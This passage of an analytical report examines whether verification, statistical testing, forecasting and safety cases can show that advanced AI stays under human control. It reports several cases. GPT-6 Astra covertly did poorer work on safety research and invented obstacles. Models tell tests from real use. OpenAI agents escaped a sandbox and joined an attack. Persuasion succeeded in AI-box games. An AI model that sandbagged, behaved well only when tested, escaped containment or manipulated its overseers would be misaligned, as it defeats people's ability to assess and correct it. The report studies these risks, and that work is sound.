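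The model was not asked to write such statements, so the result does not mean that it could not. A proof can also be meaningful without a separate specification. But anyone who saw only the 99.1% figure would have thought the programs far safer than the proofs showed.

Vempaty and colleagues also built their own system, which tied every proof to a specification. On two sets of tasks, 11% and 15% of the verified programs still failed tests that the system had not been given. If the tools and tests were sound, the specifications had probably left something out. For example, a program might be meant to find the largest number in a list, while its specification requires only that the answer not be negative. A program that always answers 0 can be validly proved to meet that specification, even though 0 is the wrong answer for the list 5, 3, 7.

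These were short exercises with known right answers, so a few tests could expose a bad specification. Nobody has a similar set of answers for testing a specification of "people keep control of this system".

Tegmark also conjectures that as networks become more intelligent, people will be able to turn a larger share of what the networks know into verified code. If so, the most capable systems might be the easiest to replace with software that people can trust. The conjecture is untested, and human skill gives some reason for caution, since a good nurse or negotiator can explain only part of what they do. His plan also requires people to build the powerful network and run it while it writes the code, so they would have to control it before they had the verified software.

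### What cheap proofs change

Omohundro wrote in 2024 that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as a person with a doctorate by 2026. AI systems have since gone further, proving major results that mathematicians had failed to prove and formalizing some of the proofs in Lean. Work like the seL4 proof, which took 20 person-years, may soon be practical for much of the software people rely on.

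The other two parts of guaranteed safe AI, the specification of harm and the world model, have not become easier to produce in the same way. A checker either accepts or rejects a proof, and developers can train a model on that signal millions of times. A specification has no such test, so although AI can suggest one and look for gaps in it, people still have to decide whether it matches what they mean. World models are in between, because scientists can test them against experiments. But those tests only cover situations scientists can observe, which do not yet include a superintelligence.

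Dickson argued that AI would not help much with the modelling until it was superintelligent, and by then the proof would be too late. This is less certain now, because AI already does some scientific work very well. But if people need a very capable system to write the world model, they cannot complete the proof before building that system.

Britain's Safeguarded AI programme has changed direction as AI has improved. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, backed it with £59 million. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes plans for a common language for writing world models and specifications and checking proofs. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the original aim in 2024 was to show that frontier AI could be economically useful in safety-critical fields.

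In November 2025 the programme cancelled a planned competition to choose a team to develop the machine learning it needed. Its leaders now expected ordinary progress in frontier models to provide many of the same abilities soon (ARIA, 2025), so they put more effort into the tools for modelling, specification and checking. Dalrymple later handed the programme over to Nora Ammann. ARIA said that the first applications would probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics.

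ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. These are sensible places to start, because engineers can say fairly precisely what a secure chip or a sealed test environment should do. But proving that these are secure would guarantee much less than proving that a human-level system will be safe in the world.

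Work on containment could still help people keep control of AI. Engineers could specify that no program inside a sandbox can send data out except through one monitored channel, and that a stop command always cuts the power. They could prove much of this before pretraining. If OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 through a flaw in the sandbox's software, such a proof might have prevented the escape.

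But the proof would not cover the people who can open the sandbox. Fox recalls five experiments from 2002 in which Yudkowsky played an AI and tried, using only a text chat, to persuade a human gatekeeper to let him out. He succeeded in three.

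## Whether testing can show safety in advance

Testing is much easier to apply to AI than proof is, because it requires only a way to recognise a failure rather than a mathematical definition of safety. Companies therefore rely on it to decide whether a model has crossed one of their danger thresholds. But ruling out a rare failure takes an enormous number of tests.

### How many tests a small risk needs

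Suppose a system fails at random on a fraction *p* of the occasions when people use it. Its chance of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row, so anyone who sees 300 clean tests can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The general requirement is

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

To rule out a failure rate of *p* with 95% confidence, testers need *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) tests without a failure, or about 3/*p* when *p* is small. That is about 3,000 tests for a failure rate of one in a thousand and about three million for one in a million. If the system fails once during testing, the number of tests needed rises to about 4.7/*p*.

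The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of *p* or worse would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through that many tests without a failure. It is not the probability that the system is safe, which also depends on how likely that was before the tests.

Some industries need very small values of *p*. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of flight. That isn't excessive. Even at that rate, there is about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. To show it by testing alone, engineers would need three billion clean hours, which is about 342,000 years on one machine. Running many copies at once shortens the wait:

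| Copies running at once | Time needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 | 342,000 years |
| 100 | 3,420 years |
| 10,000 | 34 years |
| 1,000,000 | 4 months |

AI developers can accumulate test hours more easily than aircraft makers, because software is easy to copy. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents running in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. But adding up the hours works only if an hour on each of a thousand machines reveals as much as a thousand hours on one. Mars Observer's fatal fault probably took 11 months of spaceflight to develop, so testing ten thousand copies for a month each would not have revealed it.

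Testing can also run faster than real use. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate that a system that handles only one input a month could be tested to an extremely strict standard in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. An off switch is a system of this kind, since operators seldom use it and testers could try it millions of times. Those tests would show that the switch works when nothing interferes with it, but they would provide little evidence about whether it would work on a capable AI system that had a reason to interfere.

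### Shortcuts that engineers have tried

Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, asked whether less testing would be enough. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one failure in a billion hours. On average, a machine that just met this target would run for more than a million years before failing, and 10,000 such machines running at the same time would run for 114 years before the first failure.

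Extrapolating from a program's improvement is a possible shortcut, but it can still take too long. Testers fix each bug they find and measure how often the program still fails. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of running to appear, because rare bugs take longer to find.

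Another shortcut is to have separate teams write the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. This helps less than it would if the versions failed independently, because programmers tend to make mistakes in handling the same difficult inputs. If three versions each failed independently once in a million runs, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

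Testing may not reveal that two versions of a system tend to fail together. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and both fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times more often than if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli point out that engineers could test the system for a century and most likely never see a joint failure. Developers who plan to have AI models check each other's work face the same difficulty, because models trained on much the same data may well miss the same errors.

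### What a clean record says about the future

Littlewood and Strigini asked how long a system will keep working if it has already worked perfectly for some time. For an observer who knows nothing else about it, the chance that a system with *t*₀ clean hours behind it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. It has a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000 and a 0.1% chance of lasting another 999,000. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without failing. This agrees with the rule of three. On the same assumptions, 1,000 hours without a failure leave a 5% chance that the system's failure rate is above three per thousand hours.

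Observers usually know something besides the test results, such as how the engineers designed the system. Littlewood and Strigini allow for this, but they show that the conclusion then depends mostly on what the observer believed before testing. To conclude after only a thousand hours of testing that a system has even odds of running for a million hours without failure, an observer must have more or less believed that already.

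That belief might come from a developer's record with similar products. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer again starts with no other knowledge, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A company that had built ten safe models in a row would have an 11 in 12 chance that the eleventh is safe, and about an 8% risk that it is not. That risk may be acceptable for an ordinary product, but the record is poor assurance if people could not recover from a failure. The calculation also assumes that the new model is similar to the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, so nobody could check this assumption.

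A fix can introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to be confident that it had not except to run the program for a long time again. AI developers change their systems often, and each round of further training can alter behaviour that earlier tests covered.

Some of these limits have changed. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini noted that computers had become fast and cheap enough to simulate very long tests. The main doubt was then whether engineers could trust the simulation and the method used to judge each answer. They also objected to being cited for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, because what testing can show depends on the system and the available evidence. For advanced AI, judging the answers may be the hardest part. A tester can easily see that a program has crashed, but may not be able to tell whether a long piece of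 research contains a subtle, deliberate mistake.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a good example because engineers worked out early how many miles of testing they would need, and one company has since driven almost exactly that far. In 2013, crashes involving human drivers in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they match or beat this rate.

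| What the cars have to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than people's, with no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Their own rate to within 20%, if it equals people's | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% better than people's, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million |

These figures all use 95% confidence, and the 275 million miles is 3/*p*. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test-driving them before release.

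Even the test in the first row, 275 million miles without a death, is hard for a safe fleet to pass. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have three deaths on average over that distance. A fleet twice as safe would have only about a 22% chance of having none, so it would probably fail.

Safety engineers already knew this calculation. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety specialists, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that the RAND study mentioned neither of the 1993 papers. In the same exchange, Phil Koopman called the calculation dated and said researchers had since explored many more of its limits.

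By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It reached that total by carrying passengers on public roads, several years after opening its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Use also produces evidence much faster than testing does. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles by the end of March, so they covered about 50 million in the next three months. RAND's hypothetical test fleet would have needed more than two years to drive that far.

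Waymo's cars had about 180 crashes with a reported injury, while human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with an expected 58 or so for human drivers. These differences are too large to be explained by chance.

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough to find a statistically significant difference. Passing RAND's figure of 275 million miles would not settle the question either, because that figure requires a record with no deaths. It also uses a national death rate that includes motorways and motorcycles, while Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets in its own cities.

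The data have other limits, most of which Waymo acknowledges. They leave out freeways, where its cars had driven few miles, and come from cities that get little snow. They also combine many versions of the software, so a new version could be better or worse than the average. Waymo uses a separate process of simulations, tests and structured argument to decide whether each version is ready for release. In one study, the company reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and substituted its software for one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had caused them, and 82% when it was placed in the other vehicle.

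Outside researchers have found a smaller but still large benefit. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, reports the findings of a study called *Rise of the machines*. Eric Teoh and other researchers read descriptions of individual crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The overall difference was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the cars did 4% worse. IIHS also warned that the federal reporting system could not keep track of a much larger fleet. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo reports its mileage voluntarily.

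People on both sides of the argument about AI can use this example. Waymo expanded city by city and gathered evidence along the way that could not have existed beforehand. Kalra and Paddock had recommended a similar approach, with pilot studies and rules that regulators would revise as they learned. But society could accept gathering evidence this way because a car that fails harms a few people and the rest of the fleet can stop. Advocates of waiting deny that either would be true of a superintelligence.

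### Where AI breaks the assumptions

The 3/*p* rule assumes that the system in use is the one people tested, that the tests resemble its use, and that the tests are independent and have the same chance of failure. Airliners and cars roughly meet these conditions, but AI models often do not.

Before pretraining, developers can test only a model's predecessors. Engineers facing a similar problem sometimes test the parts of a machine and calculate how the whole will behave. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that this is manageable only when few parts interact and their failures combine in simple ways. A neural network has billions of weights that all act together, and nobody can test them one at a time.

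A general-purpose model also has a very wide range of uses, and may help with homework, run a company's servers and design experiments in the same hour. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability at one site from its reliability at another. Even if a model passed three million realistic tests, the results would be consistent with up to a thousand failures a day if it handled a billion requests a day.

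Some users also try to make a model fail, and a sample of ordinary requests doesn't show how the model will respond to them. Someone who wants a harmful answer keeps changing the wording until the model gives one. A model could pass a million random tests and still fail every time on one unusual request, so its failure rate in use would depend mostly on how hard people look for such requests.

The trials are also not always independent. In OpenAI's hacking test, hundreds of agents joined the same attack, which is statistically closer to one failure than to hundreds of independent ones. Testing the agents individually might have missed the behaviour, since it depended on their working together.

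### Models that recognise tests

Software can behave differently when it is being tested. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less until it ended. The cars passed in the laboratory but exceeded the limits on the road. An AI model could similarly learn to distinguish tests from real use and behave differently, even if no one intended it to.

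Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models had begun to tell test settings from real use more often, and to exploit loopholes in tests. Developers could therefore miss dangerous abilities before release. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could tell records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Models have become much more capable since then, so the gap with people has probably narrowed or closed.

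A model that recognises a test may still behave the same way outside it. But the test results alone cannot show whether it does, because a model that behaves well only when tested could produce the same results.

Testers can need far more tests if a model recognises some of them. In the worst case, the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fraction *r* of tests, only the rest provide evidence, so testers need about 3/((1 − *r*)*p*) tests to rule out a failure rate of *p*. For a failure rate of one in a thousand, they would need 3,000 tests if the model never recognised one, 30,000 if it recognised 90%, and 300,000 if it recognised 99%. If it recognised every test, no number would be enough. Testers also do not know *r*, so they may overestimate how strong their evidence is.

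More realistic tests would lower *r*, but testers cannot safely give a model a real chance to take over.

### Poor work that nobody noticed

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone, a failure that ordinary tests would be likely to miss. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items for the tasks described as safety research and about 16% for the others.

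On a normal test, a score of 10% would look like a lack of ability. The problem showed only in the comparison, which OpenAI made because employees were already suspicious. OpenAI's automatic monitors mostly missed the behaviour. Knowing which test to run was a bigger obstacle than the number of tests. Once somebody knows what to compare, about 500 items in each version give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size, if the items are independent.

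The finding also shows that a clean test result for one model is weak evidence about the next. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had essentially no gap between the two kinds of work, so testing it for this problem would have given no reason to expect the problem in Astra. Astra's gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good outputs, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

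The drop is somewhat less alarming because it coincided with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and some of the tasks involved things like teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. But developers hope to use AI for much of their safety research, including testing later models, and a model that quietly does that work badly could weaken the evidence on whether those later models are safe.

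### Predicting large models from small ones

Developers cannot test a model before pretraining it, but they can train much smaller models in the same way and extend the trend. This has worked very well for one quantity, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss tends to fall along a smooth curve as developers use more computing power. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss soon after training began, using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power.

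Such curves hold for a particular way of training, and developers keep finding better ways to train. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss on the company's own code. METR analysed the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, the formulas for these curves, would suggest a slowdown.

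METR's result shows that an outsider who extended the trend of the previous four years would have badly mispredicted the quantity that researchers understand best. A government that used old curves to predict which training run might reach human level could be several models late. Because METR measured progress over time, its result does not show that forecasts based on small models trained by the new methods would have been wrong.

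Loss is also only loosely related to what a model can do. GPT-4's developers tested whether it could judge if a bet was sensible from the odds, regardless of whether the bet won. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on this task, but GPT-4 answered almost perfectly. The improvement was welcome, but a dangerous ability could appear just as unexpectedly.

### Safety properties that people can forecast

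Researchers have nevertheless forecast some kinds of failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied how to predict rare failures when a developer tests thousands of requests and the public then sends billions. They estimated how likely each test request was to produce a harmful answer, even if the chance was tiny. Most requests had almost no chance of doing so, but a few had a much higher chance. The highest chance they found rose in a regular way as they looked at more requests, so they could extend the pattern to requests they had not tried. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested, and covered behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry or seeking power.

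This improves on 3/*p* because near misses provide information that a count of failures omits. Similarly, a bridge inspector learns more by measuring the length of each crack than by recording only that the bridge is still standing. However, the method requires the finished model, and its forecasts apply only if later requests resemble the tested ones.

Developers often train a model to earn a high score from a second model, which imitates human judgement. If they push this too far, the score keeps rising while the real quality of the work falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that simple formulas described this decline, and that the numbers in those formulas changed smoothly as the scoring model grew. Someone who had measured small scoring models could therefore estimate how far it was safe to push a larger one. The experiment used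 another model in place of people to judge real quality, so it is weaker evidence of how the formulas would work with human judges.

In both cases, the failure appeared in a mild form before it became serious. The same may be true of many problems with advanced AI, including giving harmful answers and chasing a score. A mild early form is much less likely when a failure requires a new ability, or when a model would show it only if it had a real opportunity. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol did not show even a mild form of Astra's poor work on safety research.

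Before pretraining, a developer could still train a series of small models by the planned method and publish a predicted range for each property it knows how to measure. It could then check the predictions at intervals as the large model trains. If a result fell outside its range, the developer would know, while it could still stop the training, that the small models were no longer a reliable guide. The result would not show that the large model was dangerous.

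## How much evidence would be enough, and who would judge it

Proofs, tests and forecasts can each support part of a claim that people will control an AI system, but somebody still has to combine them and decide whether they are enough. Engineers in dangerous industries do this with a safety case. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) requires one from every licensed nuclear site. In its consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), ONR asks for one at each stage of an installation's life.

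Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is a fact people can trust, such as a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose a factory keeps a robot arm behind a fence with one gate:

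| Part of the case | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The arm will not hit anyone who walks in through the gate |
| Argument | Opening the gate cuts the power, the arm then stops within half a second, and nobody can reach it in less than two |
| Evidence | 3,000 test stops without a failure, and the measured distance from the gate to the arm |
| Possible rebuttal | Workers in a hurry may tape down the switch on the gate |

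Engineers call such a rebuttal a defeater. The factory could answer it by fitting a switch that nobody can tape down, or by narrowing the claim to workers who follow the rules. The 3,000 stops show, with 95% confidence, only that the power cut fails less than about once in a thousand attempts. Whoever judges the case has to decide whether that is good enough.

### A case made before training

Engineers can measure the robot arm because it exists. Lee and colleagues point out that a traditional safety case relies on a precise design with known ways of failing, whereas developers discover an AI model's abilities after training it.

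Nuclear regulators consider plants before they are built. According to ONR, a safety case in the early design stages is mostly a statement of intentions, claims and principles, and the developed arguments and evidence come later. This is reasonable for a reactor, because an unfuelled reactor cannot melt down and the regulator can still refuse permission to load the fuel. But an AI model might become dangerous during training. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that a sufficiently powerful model could copy its weights to outside computers or manipulate its overseers before training was complete.

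A case made before pretraining would not have to show that the model was safe to release. It would have to show that the developer could train and test the model without losing control of it, which would probably require claims like these:

| Claim | Evidence available before pretraining | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Operators can stop the training at any moment | Tests of the stop command, and proofs about its software | A trial against a capable model that interferes |
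| The model cannot get out of the training computers | Proofs about the sandbox, and attacks on it by people and earlier models | An attack by the new model |
| Its abilities will stay within a stated range | Forecasts from small models trained in the same way | A reliable link between those forecasts and dangerous abilities |
| It will accept correction | The behaviour of earlier models | Any observation of this one |
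| Staff will notice trouble in time | Drills with planted faults | Knowledge of how a more capable model might hide trouble |

The evidence of safety is strongest for the safeguards around the model and weakest for the model itself. A developer could therefore argue that the safeguards would contain even a model with bad goals. That argument would have to be very strong, because OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandbox in July 2026, and they were much less capable than a superintelligence would be.

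Hastings-Woodhouse considers what rules the US government should adopt if it took over the development of human-level AI, without saying whether it should take over. Technical teams would present a safety case to a board of experts at a series of checkpoints, the first before pretraining. They could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. If they could not make an adequate case, they would have to stop, even if the only reason was that nobody yet knew how to make one.

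She then concedes that watertight cases for very advanced models may be impossible before developers can train them, and concludes that pauses are likely. But a pause may not produce the missing evidence, because a board that keeps to its standard may forbid the training run that would have provided it. Relaxing the standard to allow that run would remove the protection of the first checkpoint.

Researchers could use a pause to improve sandboxes, stop commands and drills, and learn more about how existing models work, but they could not observe a model that nobody had trained. The board might instead approve only a small increase in capability, so that evidence from existing models would be more likely to apply. People who expect the dangerous change to come suddenly would still object.

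### What risk people tolerate

"Watertight" is also a vague standard, and the nuclear industry uses numbers instead. After a public inquiry into a proposed power station, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then licensed Britain's reactors, explained its limits to the public in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). The document distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones. People accept a risk if they are content to leave it roughly as it is. They tolerate a risk if they live with it for some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it properly, and expect further reductions where possible.

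Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) would tolerate at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, or 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear stations, The Independent reported in *Nuclear disaster 'is million-to-one chance'*. The 1 in 10,000 figure was about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident, while HSE put the risk of death by lightning at 1 in 10 million. Operators below the limit still had to reduce the risk as far as was reasonably practicable. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the US regulator limits the frequency of accidents instead, requiring designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

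HSE's figures limit the risk to any one person, so they are a poor guide to a disaster that could kill everyone, where each person's risk equals the chance of the disaster. Among eight billion people, a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would allow an average of 800,000 deaths a year. A reactor accident that killed 1,000 people once in 100,000 years would cause an average of one death a century. For AI to cause no more deaths than that on average, the chance of extinction would have to be below about 1 in 800 billion a year, which no test could show.

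Supporters of building AI could reply that the risk people tolerate depends on what they gain. HSE estimated that a 40-year-old man in Britain had about a 1 in 600 chance of dying within a year. If AI medicine halved that chance, the benefit to him would far outweigh an added risk of 1 in 10,000. This is Bostrom's argument on a small scale, and like his model, it leaves out everyone not yet born.

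In a talk in December 2023, Tegmark proposed that human-level AI should be illegal without provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds. He compared this to the rule against selling a drug without figures for how many people will suffer side effects. The proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer but requires less than a full proof. Tegmark did not say what the figure should be, so a developer could meet the requirement by showing that the risk was below 30%. Developers also couldn't get the figure as drug companies do, by counting side effects in volunteers, because nobody can count how often people lose control of superintelligence.

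### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Even a very low figure may not be reassuring. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is the risk *if the calculation is sound*. The full risk has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a billion. Its reasoning looks solid, so a reader thinks there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw, and only a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 1 in a million to the report's 1 in a billion. The total is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Lowering that figure to 1 in a trillion would hardly change the total.

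The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Other fields may do better, but many flawed papers are never retracted.

Their main example is the Large Hadron Collider, the machine near Geneva in which the physics laboratory CERN smashes protons together. Before it started, some people feared that it might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth, or "strange matter" that would convert the planet into more of itself. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) found no danger. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have already caused more than 3 × 10²² collisions on Earth at least as energetic as the collider's. These collisions are equivalent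 to running the collider's whole programme about 100,000 times, and they have not destroyed the Earth.

Physicists worried about one difference between cosmic-ray collisions and those in the collider. Anything a cosmic ray creates tends to fly off at high speed, while something made in the collider might move slowly enough to stay in the Earth. Ellis and colleagues answered that very dense stars would stop even fast-moving black holes, and those stars have survived too. They also expected any such black hole to evaporate almost at once.

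Ord and colleagues praised this use of several arguments, since a later one can still hold if an earlier one fails. In the example above, a second, independent argument with the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw would reduce the total risk from 1 in a million to about 2 in a billion. They still thought the safety report should not be the final word. If society would tolerate an average of 1,000 deaths from the experiment, and the report had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good reason to assume it was that low.

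The safety case for an earlier American collider shows why flaws in an argument matter. One influential analysis put the collider's risk below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap. The argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would have been alive to notice if the Earth had not survived. When they corrected for this, the estimated risk fell below 1 in a trillion per year.

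Experts had missed a flaw in an important safety argument, but its conclusion was still right. This partly supports the physicists, because a mistake in a reassuring argument does not by itself make disaster likely. The result depends heavily on the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit people have very little idea about. But the physicists could also be far too confident. Michelangelo Mangano, who helped write CERN's review, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), and no human argument is anywhere near that reliable.

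HSE made a similar correction for nuclear power. Engineers had calculated that the yearly chance of an uncontrolled release of radioactivity was about 1 in a million. HSE judged that factors nobody could then quantify might raise it to almost 1 in 100,000.

For AI, correcting a risk estimate for the chance that the argument behind it is flawed hardly matters while the estimates are large. It might change 10% to 10.001%. The correction would matter a great deal if a developer offered a tiny figure as a reason to go ahead. If the judges thought there was a 10% chance that the developer's argument was flawed, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it was, the risk would be at least 1%, however small the developer's own figure. Physicists could lower both chances because events like those in their experiment had already happened many times in nature, but there is no such record for superintelligence.

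### A coding agent and a warning of extinction

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) applies safety-case methods to two very different decisions. In the first, an invented company called RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people, wanted an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the experts who make the safety case and the manager who has to act on it.

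Their main claim was that the agent had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. They defined unacceptable harm as a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. They assigned half of this risk to human malice, a quarter to the agent's mistakes, and a quarter to scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues a goal of its own.

The team had hoped to reuse a Google DeepMind safety case based on the claim that the model lacked the skills to scheme successfully. But that case depended on Google's own oversight of the model, left known objections unanswered, and covered only much larger harms. The team therefore added checks on the agent's code and physical limits on the robots that would work regardless of what the software did. Most of the evidence for these safeguards did not exist yet. The team ended up asking whether to pay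 for more controls and evidence, instead of whether to deploy the agent.

In the exercise, the safety case was useful before anyone had enough evidence to approve the system, because the company could use it to decide what to build and measure next. The exercise also shows how easily a number can look better supported than it is. The team listed among the unanswered objections to the case that nobody had derived the 1 in 10,000 target. RobotCorp also had an advantage that a developer of human-level AI would lack, because most of the harm had to pass through a robot arm, and engineers can limit how hard an arm pushes.

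The second decision was whether governments should sign the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barrett and colleagues divided the book's argument into four claims:

1. Current techniques can produce superintelligence.
2. Its goals would not be compatible with human survival.
3. It would overpower people's attempts to control it.
4. People could not recover from the first fatal failure.

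The conclusion depends on all four claims. The case for a treaty depends on two more: that a treaty is the best way to prevent the catastrophe, and that governments must act now. The book argues for these two far less fully. Barrett and colleagues suspected that nobody could dismiss all the serious objections, so they did not expect to be able to state a confidence level for the whole argument.

Much depends on the burden of proof. Someone who gave each of the four claims an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would put the risk of catastrophe at 41%. Someone who gave each a 10% chance would still put it at 1 in 10,000. A developer who had to show a lower risk than that would need very strong evidence against at least one claim, not just reasons to doubt each of them.

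Barrett and colleagues also set out how the judges' task changes as less evidence becomes available:

| What people are judging | What they can check |
|---|---|
| A system that exists and that they can test directly | Whether the answer is right |
| A system that exists but that nobody can test fully | Part of the answer |
| An unbuilt system of a familiar kind | Whether the argument fits precedent and accepted theory |
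| An unbuilt system unlike any before it | The quality of the reasoning and of the process that led experts to agree |

Licensing authorities often approve familiar kinds of system, such as a new reactor, before anyone builds them. Barrett and colleagues put RobotCorp's system in this group and superintelligence in the last group. A developer could reasonably object that its next model is just a larger version of the previous one. Yudkowsky would answer that a system able to overpower people differs in kind from one that cannot. Precedent can fail even between neighbouring models, as it did when Astra covertly did poor work on safety research.

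### Who would judge

Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, expects a plant's operator to build the safety case, because the operator is responsible for safety and has to run the plant. The regulator then decides whether the case is adequate. Under AI companies' safety frameworks, the developer mostly does both.

Developers know their systems best, but they also want to go ahead. Four of the five physicists who reviewed the Large Hadron Collider worked at CERN. That does not make their argument wrong, and they published it, so anyone could check it. Specialists can still be poor judges of what risk other people should bear. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study, describes a team of physicists who assessed an earlier American collider. On one set of assumptions, they found that the chance of catastrophe was below 1 in 5,000, which they called "a comfortable margin of error". After another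 physicist, Adrian Kent, criticised their analysis, they changed the figure to 1 in 50,000 and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable.

Hastings-Woodhouse would give the decision to a civilian board with legal power to refuse a training run. A separate team would estimate the risk at each checkpoint, so that the people who wanted the project to succeed would not also measure its dangers. She models the board partly on American nuclear regulators, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms.

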